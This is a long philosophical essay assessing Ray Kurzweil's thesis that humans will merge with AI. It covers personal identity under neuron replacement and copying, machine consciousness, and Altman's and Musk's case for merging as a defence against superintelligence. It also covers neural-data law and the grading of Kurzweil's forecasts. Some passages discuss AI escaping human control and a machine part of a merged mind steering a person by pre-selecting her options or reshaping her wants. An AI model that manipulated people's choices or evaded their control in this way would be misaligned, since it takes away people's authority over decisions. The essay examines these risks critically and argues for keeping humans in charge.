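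Philosophers now usually imagine the brain being replaced one neuron at a time. In Chalmers's version, tiny robots each attach themselves to a neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place. He supposes that they replace 1 percent of a man called Dave's brain every month for a hundred months. Dave is still Dave after the first month, and no later month seems more likely to kill him than the first. So the fully artificial Dave of the hundredth month should also be Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing 1 percent of his brain killed him at some point. That is even harder to maintain if the steps are smaller, because replacing a single neuron would then have to kill him, and people lose neurons all the time.

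Copying leads to the opposite conclusion. Kurzweil imagined somebody scanning him in his sleep, building a perfect replica, and telling him in the morning that his old body and brain were no longer needed. He wrote that he "may beg to differ". The replica would remember being him, but from its first moment it would have experiences that he didn't share, and he might never learn that it existed. He concluded that the copy would not be him, even if somebody then destroyed the original.

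But gradual replacement could end with exactly the same machine as copying a person and destroying the original. Kurzweil saw this and inferred that "gradual replacement also means the end of me". Since the body also replaces its own matter, he then wondered whether someone who merely resembled him was constantly taking his place. He kept patternism without resolving the problem.

### Schneider's two objections

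Schneider thinks the dilemma shows that patternism is false. In Nautilus, she describes the theory of mind behind patternism, which holds that the mind is the algorithm the brain runs. An algorithm can run on two computers at once, but a person can't be two people.

Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, adapts a case from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In 2080 a machine scans an astronaut's brain, destroying it in the process, and sends the information to a distant planet, where another machine builds a replica from new matter. Her argument runs as follows:

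1. If patternism is true, anyone with exactly the astronaut's pattern is the astronaut.
2. The machine could have made the replica without harming the astronaut.
3. In that case the replica would not be the astronaut, who would still be on Earth.
4. Whether the replica is the astronaut can't depend on whether somebody else is alive.
5. So the replica is not the astronaut even when the scan destroys her, and patternism is false.

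Kurzweil has already accepted the third step. That leaves him only the fourth to attack, or else he must add something to patternism.

Schneider then extends the argument to a patient who has 1 percent of her neurons replaced at each visit to the doctor. After the last replacement, she consists of new matter, like the replica. No particular visit could have turned her into a replica, so Schneider concludes that even mild enhancements would be fatal if the pattern were all there was to a person. This argument is less convincing. A man who loses one hair at a time will end up bald, although no single hair makes him so, and it doesn't follow that he was bald all along. The patient, unlike the replica, also went on living and thinking between visits, and that difference may matter.

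Her other objection, which involves no copying, uses an example that the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published in 1785. A boy was flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As an officer, he remembered the flogging and captured an enemy flag. Later, as a general, he remembered capturing the flag but had forgotten the flogging. If sharing memories makes people identical, then the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, yet the boy is not the general. To avoid this contradiction, a patternist has to allow a person's pattern to change.

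In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone who keeps adding chips over the years and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" She finds no principled line between a change that seems harmless, such as deleting a few bad chess habits, and one that doesn't, such as erasing someone's whole childhood. She thinks the useful enhancements probably fall between these extremes. A chip that greatly enlarged working memory, or a new sense such as a bat's echolocation, might be too sharp a break for the person to remain the same.

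Uploading by scanning is open to the objection that it only makes a copy of the person, even if it reproduces the pattern perfectly. Kurzweil's cloud neocortex doesn't copy anyone, at least at first, but it changes the pattern enormously. Whether a person can survive that much change is therefore the more pressing question for the merger thesis, although the puzzle about copies is better known.

### What could make it survival

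One reply is that survival depends on a continuous process. Chalmers argues that if Dave stays conscious while robots replace his neurons one by one, he has a single stream of consciousness throughout, which is very strong grounds for saying that he survived. The astronaut has no such stream. Likewise, a ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces every plank over the years, whereas a duplicate built from scratch arguably isn't the same ship. In her 2019 book, Schneider considers a similar fix, which would require a person to keep the same pattern and also follow an unbroken path through space and time.

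Continuity of consciousness can't be necessary for remaining the same person, though. During some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient to about 18 degrees Celsius and stop the circulation for half an hour, and the brain shows no measurable electrical activity. The patients still wake up as themselves. Their identity must have been preserved by a structure rather than by ongoing consciousness, which is consistent with both the patternist and the biological view. Chalmers also notes that the transfer could take hours instead of years, then minutes, then seconds. If the person survives all of these, it is hard to explain why an instantaneous transfer would kill them.

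Someone could instead deny Schneider's fourth step by adopting Robert Nozick's 1981 view that a person survives as whichever later being continues her most closely. That being is the astronaut herself if she lives, and the replica if she dies. But suppose the scan injures her and she dies an hour after the replica wakes up. Either the replica becomes her at that moment, on another planet and without noticing anything, or she doesn't survive, though she would have if she had died before the replica woke up.

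Parfit's own, more radical answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) was that identity is not what matters. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies. Both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, because they are two people. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that he had lived, and it would be odd if the success of the other half killed him. Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation he called R, which consists of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, with the right kind of cause. A person can have this relation to two successors at once.

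If Parfit is right, a good copy is about as good as ordinary survival, and Kurzweil was wrong to object when his visitors came for his old body. Few people would find that easy to believe. Parfit's view also weakens the forecast that "we" will be millions of times more intelligent. R, the psychological relation he thinks matters in survival, comes in degrees, so the forecast becomes only that there will be very intelligent beings related to us, perhaps distantly.

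Philosophers disagree about whether the merged person would be the same person. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked whether someone teleported using new matter survives. Of these, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. Among those with a psychological view of identity, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those with a biological view. A larger survey in 2020 asked about uploading, and about 27 percent chose survival and 54 percent death. Chalmers leans towards optimism about instant uploading but would hesitate to undergo it, though he would happily choose gradual uploading.

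### From 1 percent to 99.9999 percent

Kurzweil's merger adds to a brain instead of replacing it. Suppose an implant supplies 1 percent of a woman's mental capacity, and the machine part then grows until it supplies 99.9999 percent. She hasn't lost any neurons, but her total capacity is now 990,000 times what it was.

This is much faster than Chalmers's transfer. If each step can add at most 1 percent of the new total, the growth takes about 1,370 steps. At one step a month, it would take 114 years. To finish in fifteen years, she would have to take a step every four days.

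However, capacity is a poor measure of whether someone is still the same person. A woman who inherits a huge library is no different until she reads some of it. A fifty-year-old remembers almost nothing from before she was five and knows far more than she did then, but nobody thinks the five-year-old died. For a patternist, the answer depends on how far the added part changes what the merged person remembers, believes and wants.

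Parfit's answer to the problem of Reid's general also applies here. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if enough direct links join them, and he suggested at least half the number that normally hold from one day to the next. A person continues through a chain of strongly connected days, even if the first and last days have no direct link. The general is the same person as the boy because the chain runs through the officer. Chalmers applies a similar standard to enhancement, and thinks it reasonable to say that someone survives a complete overhaul of her mind if each stage is continuous enough with the one before.

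Such a chain can connect a person to someone with entirely different psychological traits. If somebody keeps 99.9 percent of her traits each day and loses the rest for good, every link in the chain is very strong, but after fifteen years she has only 0.4 percent of the original traits. In a case adapted from Parfit, a surgeon could turn her into a replica of Greta Garbo through small daily changes. Hardly anyone would say she had survived, even though she would pass the test every day.

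Kurzweil can answer that a merger doesn't have to erase anything. The woman could keep all her memories and loyalties and gain others. This is a good reply as long as the old traits still influence what she does. There is a strong case that she is still there if she remembers a promise to her sister and keeps it, but a memory that is just one record among billions and has no effect on her actions does little to preserve her.

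The idea faces a harder test if the connection fails. Suppose the machine part has learned her memories over the years and keeps thinking after the link breaks. The woman in the chair has her original brain, but the computer has 999,999 millionths of the merged mind's capacity. If she is whichever of them continues the merged mind more closely, she may now be the computer, and her children would be looking after a stranger with their mother's brain. I find that very hard to accept, which suggests that a living brain, while it remains, matters much more to who she is than its share of the capacity.

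### Would the machine part be conscious?

Even a perfect copy of someone's pattern might have no experiences. It would talk about the taste of coffee as the original person did, but without tasting anything. Most people would not consider that survival, whatever theory of identity they hold.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that this would not happen if the machine had the same functional organisation as the brain. Functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, in enough detail to fix how the system would behave. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon duplicate of his brain would experience nothing. He then imagines chips replacing his neurons one at a time until he has become such a duplicate. Each chip responds to its neighbours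 exactly as the neuron did, so his behaviour never changes. If the supposition is true, his experience must disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly as chips replaced a person's neurons, replacing one neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience. Someone could then make that experience blink on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this.

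If the experience faded, there would be someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of the noise when he hears a distant rumble, and of a throbbing headache when he feels a twinge. Joe is conscious and rational, but he is wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would not fade. He offers the argument as a reason to favour one view over another, not as a proof.

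Its weak point is Joe's testimony. With the chips, Joe will describe bright red no matter what he sees, so his words aren't evidence either way. Moravec's button has the same problem, because a perfect imitation of the brain would also imitate the patient's satisfaction. Real people can also be badly wrong about their experience, as when patients whose visual cortex no longer works insist that they can see. Chalmers would reply that these patients have brain damage and Joe doesn't, but the dispute is about whether replacing neurons with chips is a kind of damage.

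Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, raises a similar doubt about a companion argument. Chalmers imagines a switch that alternates between a piece of brain and a silicon substitute that produces different experiences. The subject's experiences would "dance" without his noticing, which Chalmers thinks absurd. Schwitzgebel answers that introspection might well miss a real difference if the rest of the brain receives exactly the same signals.

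The American philosopher John Searle took the opposite view to Chalmers's. He held that brains produce consciousness through their biology, as stomachs digest food, and that a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet. In 1992 he described a patient who goes blind as chips replace his brain, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. The case is flawed because if the patient is horrified, something in his brain must have changed, yet the case assumes that everything in it works as before. Searle would have done better to imagine a patient who loses his sight without being able to notice.

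Later biological accounts question whether the replacement is possible. Besides firing, neurons respond to hormones, keep themselves alive and release gases that spread to their neighbours. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on neurons keeping themselves alive, and that no chip could do everything a neuron does. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this is compatible with Chalmers's principle that anything with the right organisation is conscious, since perhaps only neurons and similar cells can have that organisation.

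Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another, whatever program they run. Under this theory, chips wired together like neurons might be conscious, while an ordinary computer simulating the same neurons would have almost no experience. This is a problem for Kurzweil's virtual neurons, because they are programs.

Even if the fading-qualia argument succeeds, it does not show that a merged person has more experience. It concerns chips that take over the work of existing neurons, whereas the cloud neocortex adds to them. The added part might have no experience, or it might have its own, separate from the person's. The person could survive either outcome. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and people born without one are still conscious, so a mind can have a very large part that contributes little or nothing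 to experience. But Kurzweil promises in his 2024 book that merging will expand our "intelligence and consciousness", and consciousness would expand only if the added part shared in the person's experience.

Kurzweil's account of consciousness in the book doesn't show that the merged person will be the same person. According to the Cato Institute, he borrows Chalmers's idea of "panprotopsychism", which he takes to mean that consciousness is a fundamental force that complex information processing "awakens". (Chalmers speaks of basic properties of matter rather than a force.) Even if this is true, it leaves open how much complexity is enough, and whether a brain and a data centre would awaken one consciousness or two. Kurzweil also suggests that a person's consciousness "may somehow encompass all copies" of the information that defines her, although in 2005 he was sure that a copy would be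 someone else. He describes no mechanism that would let one copy feel what happens to another.

In practice, Kurzweil judges consciousness by behaviour. He argues that, for moral reasons, we should assume that any being that acts conscious is conscious, since a mistake could mean ignoring real suffering. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would believe a machine was conscious if it validly passed the Turing test, and that appearing conscious is as good as being conscious, "at least for you". This is a sensible rule for how to treat others, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to replace her own brain, because she wants to know what the result will be like for her and can't learn that from other people's opinion of it.

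The AI industry is also divided over machine consciousness. Fortune quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who expects many and perhaps most researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says that "AIs are not conscious" and must stay that way. He also warmly endorsed Kurzweil's 2024 book, although a cloud neocortex built on Suleyman's principle that AI must not be conscious would add nothing to anyone's experience.

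### Small implants and large replacements

The objections apply to different procedures, and today's implants escape most of them.

| Procedure | Copying | Changed pattern | If machines can't be conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant that reads the motor cortex | no objection | no objection | experience stays the same |
| Implant that stimulates deep in the brain | no objection | an objection in some cases | the living brain still has experiences |
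| Cloud neocortex added to a living brain | an objection if the link breaks | a strong objection | the added part feels nothing |
| Exact replacement, neuron by neuron | disputed | no objection | experience ends |
| Scan that destroys the brain | a strong objection | no objection if the copy is exact | experience ends |

Noland Arbaugh's cursor implant replaces none of his neurons, so even Schneider's argument about replacing 1 percent at a time doesn't apply to it. But a small device can change a person's character a great deal. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic, and he ran up debts. Without it he was calm but bedridden. His doctors turned it off and asked him to decide, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They treated him throughout as one man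 with two states of mind, which seems right despite the change in his character.

A merger also avoids the worst dangers while the living brain remains. If the machine part feels nothing, the woman still has the experiences her own neurons give her. But neurons age, and Kurzweil looks forward to a time when our brains "are backed up on a more advanced digital substrate". When her biological brain finally fails, 99.9999 percent of her capacity will still be running. On a biological view she would have died, though Kurzweil would say she had lost a millionth of herself.

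## Whether the added intelligence would be human intelligence

Even if the woman whose mind is now 99.9999 percent machine has survived, the merger thesis requires the added intelligence to be hers. Kurzweil calls the total "ours", which can mean that people made the machines, that they direct them, or that the machines do part of people's own thinking. He mostly argues that people made the machines, but his thesis requires the machines to be part of people's thinking.

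### The argument from origin

Kurzweil counts nonbiological intelligence as human because a civilisation of humans and machines produces it. In The Futurist he added that it would be based at least partly on a human-made version of a working brain. Engineers have since trained language models on human writing instead, so the models draw on human thought without copying a brain. Kurzweil's latest version of the argument fits these models better. He told Fortune that people have already put "language and purpose" inside a machine, and that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans".

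The fact that people made the machines is a poor reason to call the machines' intelligence human. Parents make their children and teach them to speak, but a daughter's skill at physics does not make her mother better at it. Suppose that in 2045 the world's machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, run their own affairs, and have never been connected to a brain. If human origin were enough, human intelligence would have multiplied a billionfold without anyone merging with a machine, even if people had died out in 2044. Hans Moravec was willing to accept something like this outcome, and called such machines our "mind children". Kurzweil promises more, because he expects people to still exist and to be more intelligent themselves.

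Human origin isn't necessary either. Kurzweil often points out that AI did not come from Mars. But if it had, and surgeons connected it to a patient's brain so well that she used it exactly as she uses her own memory, it would be as much a part of her mind as a valve from a pig is part of another patient's heart.

The origin of the machines may still matter, because machines trained on human writing use human concepts and may care about some of the things people care about. They would probably make better heirs than machines built by Martians. That is a reason to worry less about being succeeded, but it doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Kurzweil writes in The Futurist that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". If people can't control an intelligence and it does none of their thinking, they can call it theirs only because they made it.

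### What one millionth of a mind decides

A small part of a system can direct a much larger one, so the brain's influence in a merged mind need not depend on its share of the computation. If it did, a brain joined to a machine with a million times its capacity would have about a millionth of the influence. The hypothalamus makes up about 0.3 percent of the brain's weight, but it regulates hunger and thirst, which the rest of the brain spends much of its time satisfying. Similarly, the sole owner of a company with a million employees does about a millionth of its thinking but can still close it down. Musk has made a similar point about the cortex, which is more intelligent than the older parts of the brain but largely serves their wants. He thinks a digital layer might serve both the cortex and those older parts.

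Both comparisons are too reassuring. The cortex and the hypothalamus share a body, so a cortex that ignored hunger would starve with the rest of the animal, whereas a data centre could keep running if its user starved. The owner of the company can go to court if his employees disobey him, but they can still often mislead him.

The brain's influence also depends on what information reaches it. Someone who makes one considered decision a minute makes about a thousand in a waking day. If the machine part has a million times the brain's computing power and makes decisions at the same rate per unit of computing, it makes about a billion a day, and the person can review only one in a million. The machine part has to select which decisions the person reviews, because nothing else is fast enough.

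Suppose the machine considers a million plans for a woman's career and shows her three. Picking one plan out of a million takes about 20 bits of selection in Ashby's sense. The machine supplies more than 18 of those bits, and she supplies fewer than two. She could still be in charge if the machine rejected the other 999,997 plans by her standards. If it used its own, it had mostly made the choice before she saw the three plans.

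A better test than share of computation is whether the outcome would have changed if she had wanted something else. If she cared more about living near her sister than about money, the machine should have shown her other plans. A brain with a millionth of the capacity could pass this test on everything it cares about. But a machine could also make the outcome match her wishes by changing what she wanted, and she would then have no control.

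A product now in development shows how a person's share in a decision could gradually shrink. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a morning in 2027 at Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals recorded outside the head into text. As she looks at some charts while wearing a headband, Conduit's model turns her "vague thoughts" into written instructions, partly by guessing what she might say, and sends them to an AI agent every ten seconds. Then she makes coffee and briefly thinks about tomorrow's lunch with a job candidate, and the agent decides to update a chart for it.

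She never asked for the chart, though she would probably have approved of it. Bashkansky expects such an AI to feel like "a natural, joyful extension of you". But a model that predicts what she would say also influences what she says, and its influence is greater when her thoughts are vaguer.

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued about handing decisions to machines. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning is that refusing becomes irrational once a machine demonstrably prevents disasters better than people do. Dario Amodei, the company's head, had said that "life-critical" decisions should go to AI. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to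 AI* (Castro, 2026), he replied that he did not want people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

A society can delegate a task and keep the authority to take it back. This would be harder inside a merged mind, because every disagreement between the brain and the machine part would raise the argument that the more competent part should decide. If the machine part were right in 99 out of 100 factual disputes, the person would do best to defer to it, and the brain would contribute little except wants. Amodei has said that people will often want to "stay in charge", even where a machine would decide better. A merged person who wanted this would need a veto that the machine part couldn't remove, and Kurzweil doesn't describe one.

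### Altman's "Merge" and Musk's Neuralink

Kurzweil looks forward to merging as a way to grow. Sam Altman and Elon Musk have recommended it mainly as a defence. In a blog post called *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first, and that two species which both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He therefore thought that joining the machines in "one team" was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humans might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the operating system.)

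Altman wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075, but he thought it was gradual and had already begun. He said it might involve electrodes in the brain, or people might just become "really close friends with a chatbot". Friends still have separate minds, so such a friendship would not fulfil the merger thesis. As evidence that the merge had begun, he said that phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. This evidence is strange because in each example machines direct people, which a defensive merger is supposed to prevent.

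Musk had been warning about AI since 2014. According to CNNMoney (2017), he decided that the warnings had made no difference and that he should try to influence the technology by developing it. He founded Neuralink in 2016 and tweeted the next year that its aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other" (Fortune, 2017).

Musk explained this more fully in a 2018 television interview (Axios' *Elon Musk*). He said humans had pushed the other primates into small corners of the world by being cleverer, and machines might do the same to humans. He wanted a "symbiosis" with AI, which he thought was about a decade away. He also wanted it for a political reason, to stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence. Medical implants were a step towards this symbiosis, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). By 2020 he had shortened the mission statement to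 "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em" (Business Insider India's *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em*).

Musk now sounds more resigned. 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reports that he said in an August 2026 interview that it was hard to imagine people controlling digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence. He hoped that a curious AI would prefer to see humanity continue, and thought it might leave people alone, much as people usually leave chimpanzees alone in the forest. In October he suggested that humanity's serving as a bootloader could count as success if superintelligence then spread beyond Earth (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026)). Mills notes that Musk still supports amplifying the brain but also expects humans to become "like pet Labradors", an outcome Neuralink was supposed to prevent.

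Altman is still investing in the merge, and OpenAI led the funding of his company Merge Labs in January 2026, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (dataojitori, 2026). But he now proposes to restrain superhuman AI, whose rise he thought in 2017 "probably cannot be stopped". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Enhancing people would then be one way to let AI companies build more capable systems.

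Perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, is a poor way to compare models with people, although OpenAI suggests using it to measure progress. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do, although those models were far less capable than people at almost everything else.

### Joining what one can't control

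The case for merging as a safety strategy has four steps:

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. People as they are now can't control it.
3. People who joined it could keep up with it, or would no longer have interests opposed to its own.
4. People should therefore join it.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that it is hard to imagine how humans will keep their "collective grasp on the world" unless the fusion of people and machines speeds up.

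The third step is the weakest. Hudson (2017) objected that Altman "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Connecting one's brain to a hostile superintelligence would be about the worst thing one could do, and people would be safe with a reliably friendly one even without a connection. Merging adds safety mainly if the machine takes its aims from the brain and has none of its own. Kurzweil can say that his cloud neocortex meets this condition, since it is meant to be more cortex and not a second agent. But companies are also building AI agents that work independently, and a merged person would have to live alongside those even if her own machine part were obedient.

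**AI is arriving first.** Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the link to the cloud only in the late 2030s. In a 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk said that AI would probably surpass human intelligence in about five years, and that people were unlikely to be in control in ten (reported by 赵 in *马斯克最新访谈*). Oreskovic describes Subsense's system as years away, if it ever leaves the laboratory. People would therefore need another way to control AI for at least several years. If that method worked, they might be able to keep using it, and if it failed, merging would come too late. AI could help design better interfaces sooner, but it can't do much to shorten a trial that tests whether an implant is still safe after five years.

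The brain would slow a merged mind down. Suppose the machine part needs one minute to do a task, and the brain has to approve ten steps at ten seconds each. The merged mind takes 160 seconds, while the machine alone would take 60. If the machine becomes a thousand times faster and the brain stays the same, the merged mind takes just over 100 seconds and the machine alone takes 0.06, which makes the merged mind about 1,700 times slower. In trading or in war, people would be under great pressure to leave the brain out.

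Musk wants to solve this with a faster connection. According to muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, he said in 2024 that a person's output averages less than one bit a second over a day. A faster connection would not help much, because thinking takes up most of the ten seconds. A better reply is that people don't have to approve every step. They could set the aims and check the results, and the law could require a human to make the most important decisions. Many countries, for example, require a judge to approve a search warrant, even though the police could act faster without that approval.

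If the machine part of a merged mind learned to predict the brain's answer correctly 999 times in 1,000, waiting for the real answer would take time and rarely change anything. But the one wrong prediction might come when the person has changed their mind.

**The machine can influence the person.** Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, though participants were free to ignore its on-screen suggestions. Their writing still leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

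A device that stimulates neurons could change a person's mood or desires without showing her anything she could reject. Even a simple device can do this by accident, as happened to the Dutch patient whose stimulator made him manic. An implant that only reads the brain avoids the problem, but a cloud neocortex can't add to a person's thinking unless it also writes to the brain.

**Competition may leave people little choice about merging.** If merged lawyers won more cases, clients would want them, and other lawyers would have to merge or find different work. Everyone might prefer that nobody merged, yet each person might still merge because others were doing it. Sports federations ban doping to prevent this kind of pressure, and the bans have some success because the federations can test athletes and exclude them. Professional bodies could perhaps do the same for lawyers, but no such body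 has the power to test an army.

Some writers would avoid most of these problems by enhancing humans first. Yudkowsky has argued for halting the development of superintelligence and using the time to make some people much more intelligent, so that they can work out how to control it. These people would start with human motives, and no machine would yet be able to bypass them. Bostrom adds in *Superintelligence* that greater insight should help more with control than with capability, because engineers can make AI more capable by trial and error, but controlling a superintelligence may have to work the first time.

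This plan would take decades. A child born from an embryo chosen for intelligence in 2027 would finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s, and governments would have to hold AI back until then. Implants might be quicker, but none has yet made a healthy person more intelligent. Enhanced people might also use their advantage for themselves, and if the halt failed, they would build superintelligence sooner. Altman and Brockman's proposal is milder, since it would let AI advance alongside people, but Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

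### Who could join, and who would own the computers

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, argues in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that very few people would be able to merge. Torres is mainly writing about uploading minds to computers, which Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 he would "love". Torres says the technology industry's rich, who live in gated communities and build bunkers, would never let the masses join them.

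This argument is about the character of billionaires and leaves out how they make their money. The makers of phones and chatbots have become rich by selling to as many people as possible. Kurzweil expects the same to happen with merging. He often says that only the rich can afford a new technology while it works badly, but almost everybody can buy it by the time it works well. His usual example is the mobile phone.

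For computing, the arithmetic supports his claim. If the price halves every sixteen months, a machine that costs $1 million today will cost about $1,000 in a little over thirteen years. But falling prices don't close the gap between rich and poor. Someone who spends $100,000 a year on computing will always have a thousand times as much as someone who spends $100, and the poorer person will always be thirteen years behind. This may hardly matter if extra computing brings diminishing returns, as it does with phones. A billionaire's phone is not much better than anyone else's. But in a competition for jobs or political power, a thirteen-year lead could be decisive.

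Surgery doesn't get cheaper as fast as chips do. Cochlear implants, which let many deaf people hear, have been on sale since the 1980s. Including surgery, they still cost tens of thousands of dollars in rich countries, and most of the adults who could benefit don't have one. A nasal spray like the one Subsense is developing would avoid the cost of surgery if it worked.

Torres also asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and Kurzweil's point about prices does not answer that. Almost all of a merged mind would run on a company's servers. Companies' financial troubles have already harmed people who depend on implants. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had a device in her head that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she and her husband had tried to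 buy it. Second Sight also got into financial trouble and stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 people had.

A person with a cloud neocortex would depend on its supplier from second to second. The company could raise the price, replace the model with one that works differently, or disconnect her. If she had no right to stop this, the added intelligence would be hers only as a rented flat is. Even if everybody had an implant, Musk's hope of breaking the corporate monopoly on intelligence would also fail, because a few companies would still control most of what people thought with.

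### The law on neural data

Existing law mainly protects information that companies record from the nervous system. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete data that one of its headsets had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment.

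In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before using sensitive data, but it covers neural data only if a company uses it, or means to use it, to identify people. California covers neural data whether or not companies use it to identify people, but it lets people limit how a company uses the data rather than requiring consent first. UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

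These definitions would only partly cover a merged person. California defines neural data as information from measuring a person's central or peripheral nervous system. A thought in her biological neurons would qualify once a device recorded it, but a thought in her virtual neurons might count only as a file on the supplier's computer. The state laws also barely cover writing to the brain. Medical device regulators do examine brain stimulation, but they mainly check whether it is safe and works as intended, which doesn't establish whose purposes it serves.

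Chile's amendment comes closest to what she would need, because it protects brain activity as well as data. If the machine were part of her mind, a police search of the server would be more like searching her head than her filing cabinet, and a supplier that changed the model would be altering a person. None of these laws treats a remote computer as part of someone's mind.

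## How the forecasts have turned out

Legislators will need such laws only if merging becomes possible. Kurzweil has predicted when it will, and people take his dates seriously partly because he has a reputation for being right. He has published predictions with dates since the 1980s, and enough of those dates have passed to test that reputation.

### Grading the predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent, and Luu notes in a review of futurists' records that people often repeat this figure.

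Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions that were a few years late, which he excused because the book dated its predictions by decade. He also read his own wording generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which he judged correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. His case for the translating telephone was better. Nobody could buy one in June 2009, but by December translation apps were among the most popular on several kinds of phone.

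According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil also graded 108 predictions from the same book and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94 percent.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers rate 105 statements about 2019.

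| Graders | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (147 predictions) | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

(Kurzweil's row leaves out the 12 percent that he called partly correct.)

### Why the scores differ so much

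Part of the gap comes from how graders divide the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, so the passage scored 50 percent even though its only interesting idea was wrong. Splitting can also lower his score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that is false, the volunteers record four errors where Kurzweil might count one.

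How graders treat partial credit matters as much. One reader, who gave credit only when every part of a prediction was right, scored Kurzweil at 10 to 20 percent, while Armstrong had given him at least 50. Graders also disagree about words such as "common". Kurzweil tends to call something common once people can buy it, while most readers expect to see it around them.

The volunteers may also have made mistakes, since some of them probably didn't know which products existed in 2009. Showing them Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again could test this, but a great many grades would have to change to raise their figure of 42 percent to Kurzweil's 86 percent.

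A score of 42 percent isn't bad for ten-year predictions about technology. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored with the same list. Some of the predictions were easy, such as the one that graders rated most accurate for 2019, that the existence of a human underclass would still be an issue. A forecaster can raise his average with easy predictions while missing most of the surprising ones.

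### Late or wrong

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the technology right and the date slightly wrong. If his forecasts came true ten years late, the merger would happen in 2055. If everything took twice as long as he expects, the forty years between his 2005 book and the Singularity would become eighty, and the date would move to 2085.

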